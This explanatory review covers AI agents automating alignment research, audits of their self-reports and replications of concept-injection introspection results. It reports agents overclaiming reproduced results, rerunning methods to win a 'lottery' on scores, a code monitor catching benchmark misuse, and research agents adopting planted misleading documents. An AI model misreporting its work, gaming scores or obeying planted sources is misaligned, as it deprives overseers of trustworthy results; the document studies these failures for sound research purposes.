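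The agents' own reports can't replace an audit. MiniMax-M2.7 reported reproducing 43 results, but the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, undercounted its successes, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

Good logs make audits much easier. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers took 50 claims from an AI agent's research and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditing model with access to the agent's organised records detected the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). Its remaining mistakes showed that having the evidence on file isn't enough if the auditor can't easily find the relevant part.

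### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The agents that Chen and colleagues built to reduce ten alignment failures go further than reproduction, because they choose what to test. For each failure, the system works as follows:

1. Four agents survey the literature and write an entry for each method, with the main idea, when it should help and a recipe.
2. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results, search the web and each choose a method.
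3. Each agent describes its method in a short paper. The system freezes this paper before any result exists, so the agent can't change its story afterwards.
4. A monitoring agent compares the paper with the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
5. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the model and shares the result with all five agents.

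The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. Each agent costs about 4 dollars per hour in model fees, so the five agents cost at most about 960 dollars for each failure, not counting GPUs and the other agents. The five agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, paid $150 an hour, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck.

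According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average over the final results of several runs, each of which involved many attempts, but the 20% is an average over all the human proposals. The same summary reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

These agents look for methods that work, but checking a belief means looking for conditions in which it fails. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that researchers should use agents mainly for experiments that could falsify a hypothesis, because agents have made publishable positive results so easy to produce. The frozen paper, the separate scoring and the code monitor would be just as useful in those experiments.

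### Do agents inherit beliefs from what they read?

AI agents certainly take methods from existing research. Chen and colleagues report that their agents mostly settled on one approach for each failure, "driven by the dominant literature". For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference training.

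The popular method may be the best one, and on two failures the agents did switch when an alternative scored better. The survey also seems to help, since removing it in one sycophancy run lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. But in two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a judge model rated as novel. In an automated audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. With only one run for each, this is weak evidence that the literature limited the agents' results on power seeking.

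*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that agents adopt false claims. The study gave research agents 100 questions and added a document supporting a false conclusion to the material they could retrieve. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the document, but an average of 54.7% did with it. Five models, including those that ran most of the agents, had classified every such document as misleading when asked to check it. So the agents probably could have caught the falsehoods, but often didn't check. Instructing agents to verify claims helped, as did having a second agent check the finished report, but neither solved the problem.

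The documents were fabricated, and the agents wrote reports without running experiments. A real inherited belief is usually partly true and appears in many papers, so it should be harder to spot. Running experiments could help, though not reliably. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an agent working on a particle physics problem correctly rejected a planted falsehood after looking at the data, then defended its own explanation with three claims that its tables contradicted. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs from before late April 2026. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and in 26% they revised a belief because it had been refuted.

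None of these studies tests whether believing that a method doesn't work stops agents from trying it. This would be easy to test in Anthropic's system. Researchers could add a false entry to the survey saying that an effective method has failed, then compare how often agents try the method with and without the entry.

### How a check can create a new false belief

A check can pass because it was too weak to find the problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability. On one of these, which measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, scores fell for the winning methods on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. All ten passed because, with 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Scores would be unlikely to fall in all ten cases if the training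 did no harm. The report's appendix states that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss, yet Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

People who want a failing method to succeed can also keep trying until it succeeds by chance. The monitor for cheating flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If a method's true score is 60 and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3, the best of 20 runs will score about 65.6 on average. Rerunning the winner with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs removes this inflation.

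The choice of judge can matter even more. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an AI research system whose papers were rated as good as the human originals 14% of the time by one judge model and 82% of the time by another. For their own benchmark, they also had people grade the runs without seeing the auditor's scores. A small team can do the same for a few dozen answers.

### The introspection result on Llama

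A failed replication of an Anthropic result shows several of these problems at once. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, October 2025) tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. The researcher injects a concept such as "oceans" by steering the model towards it, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success if the model stayed coherent, said yes and named the concept before its own text could give the concept away.

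The LessWrong post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* tried this on Meta's largest open Llama model. It used two concepts, "love" and "all caps", with five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, and ran 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and 80 trials without an injection produced no false alarms. The model's text was coherent at low strengths but never named the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but was gibberish. The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's training and isn't a general property of large models trained to be assistants.

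The null result is quite strong for the conditions tested. If the true success rate in one combination were 20%, 20 failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. At a 5% rate, they would happen 36% of the time. Across all 400 trials, the data rule out an average rate above about 0.75%. But if the effect appears at only one of the five strengths, only the 80 trials at that strength could have shown it, and they rule out rates above 3.7%.

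More trials on the same two concepts could not show how the model handles others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B and classed 258 as hard to detect. If Llama had the same share of hard concepts, two concepts chosen at random would both be hard about 27% of the time.

The layer was probably a bigger problem. The main test injected the concepts about two-thirds of the way through the network, roughly where this had worked for Claude, and the extra tests tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) had tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts over a wider range of layers in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Among coherent answers, the model reported an injection 31.7% of the time at layer 30 but 4.3% at layer 70, with no false alarms in 50 trials. It named the right concept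 12.9% of the time at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. At a rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would yield about three correct answers even if every answer were coherent. The null result is therefore consistent with the larger study, and the title of the paper reporting the null result claims more than its data support.

The post's author also listed several other possible causes, including the compressed version of the model and differences in the injection code.

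### What the other replications found

Models from several developers detect injections. Lederman and Mahowald found this ability in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and in Llama, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports it in Gemma and the open model OLMo. In OLMo, it appeared only after preference training. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So detection doesn't require Anthropic's training, although that training may still explain why Claude names the concept more often.

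*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs inside Qwen models that they had detected an injection, but these signs fade in the last layers, so counting the models' stated answers can miss them. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters did better than chance at identifying which of ten words had received an injection.

But a positive result in these experiments may not demonstrate introspection. 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which suggests that it detected an anomaly but could not identify it. Lederman and Mahowald also told their judge model to be very lenient about what counted as naming the concept, and found that it was sometimes too lenient. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but suggests that they may only be sensitive to irregularities in general.

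*Introspection or entropy?* is more sceptical. It tested 14 open models with 50 concepts, and found that an injection also made them lean more towards "yes" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the shift was no larger for the question about injected thoughts, though individual models differed widely in both directions. When the question named a concept, no model leaned significantly more towards "yes" if that concept was the one injected. Lederman and Mahowald had found little general bias towards "yes" in their two models' actual answers, so the disagreement depends partly on whether one counts answers or measures smaller shifts in probability. As commenters on the Llama post pointed out, only Anthropic could run the test with mismatched concepts on Claude.

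Lederman and Mahowald also rechecked their own controls. At some layers, models had reported injections in themselves more often than in another model, and the researchers first took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. They then found that a longer prompt about the model itself also made it report injections less often. Prompt length could explain the difference, so they withdrew the interpretation.

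The Llama test could have been more informative with the same 400 trials. Testing 50 concepts once each at four layers and two strengths would have included 100 trials at an early layer. At the larger study's rate, Llama would have named the right concept in about 13 of those if its answers were coherent. Running the same code on Gemma 3 27B, where others had found the effect, would have helped show whether the code could detect introspection.
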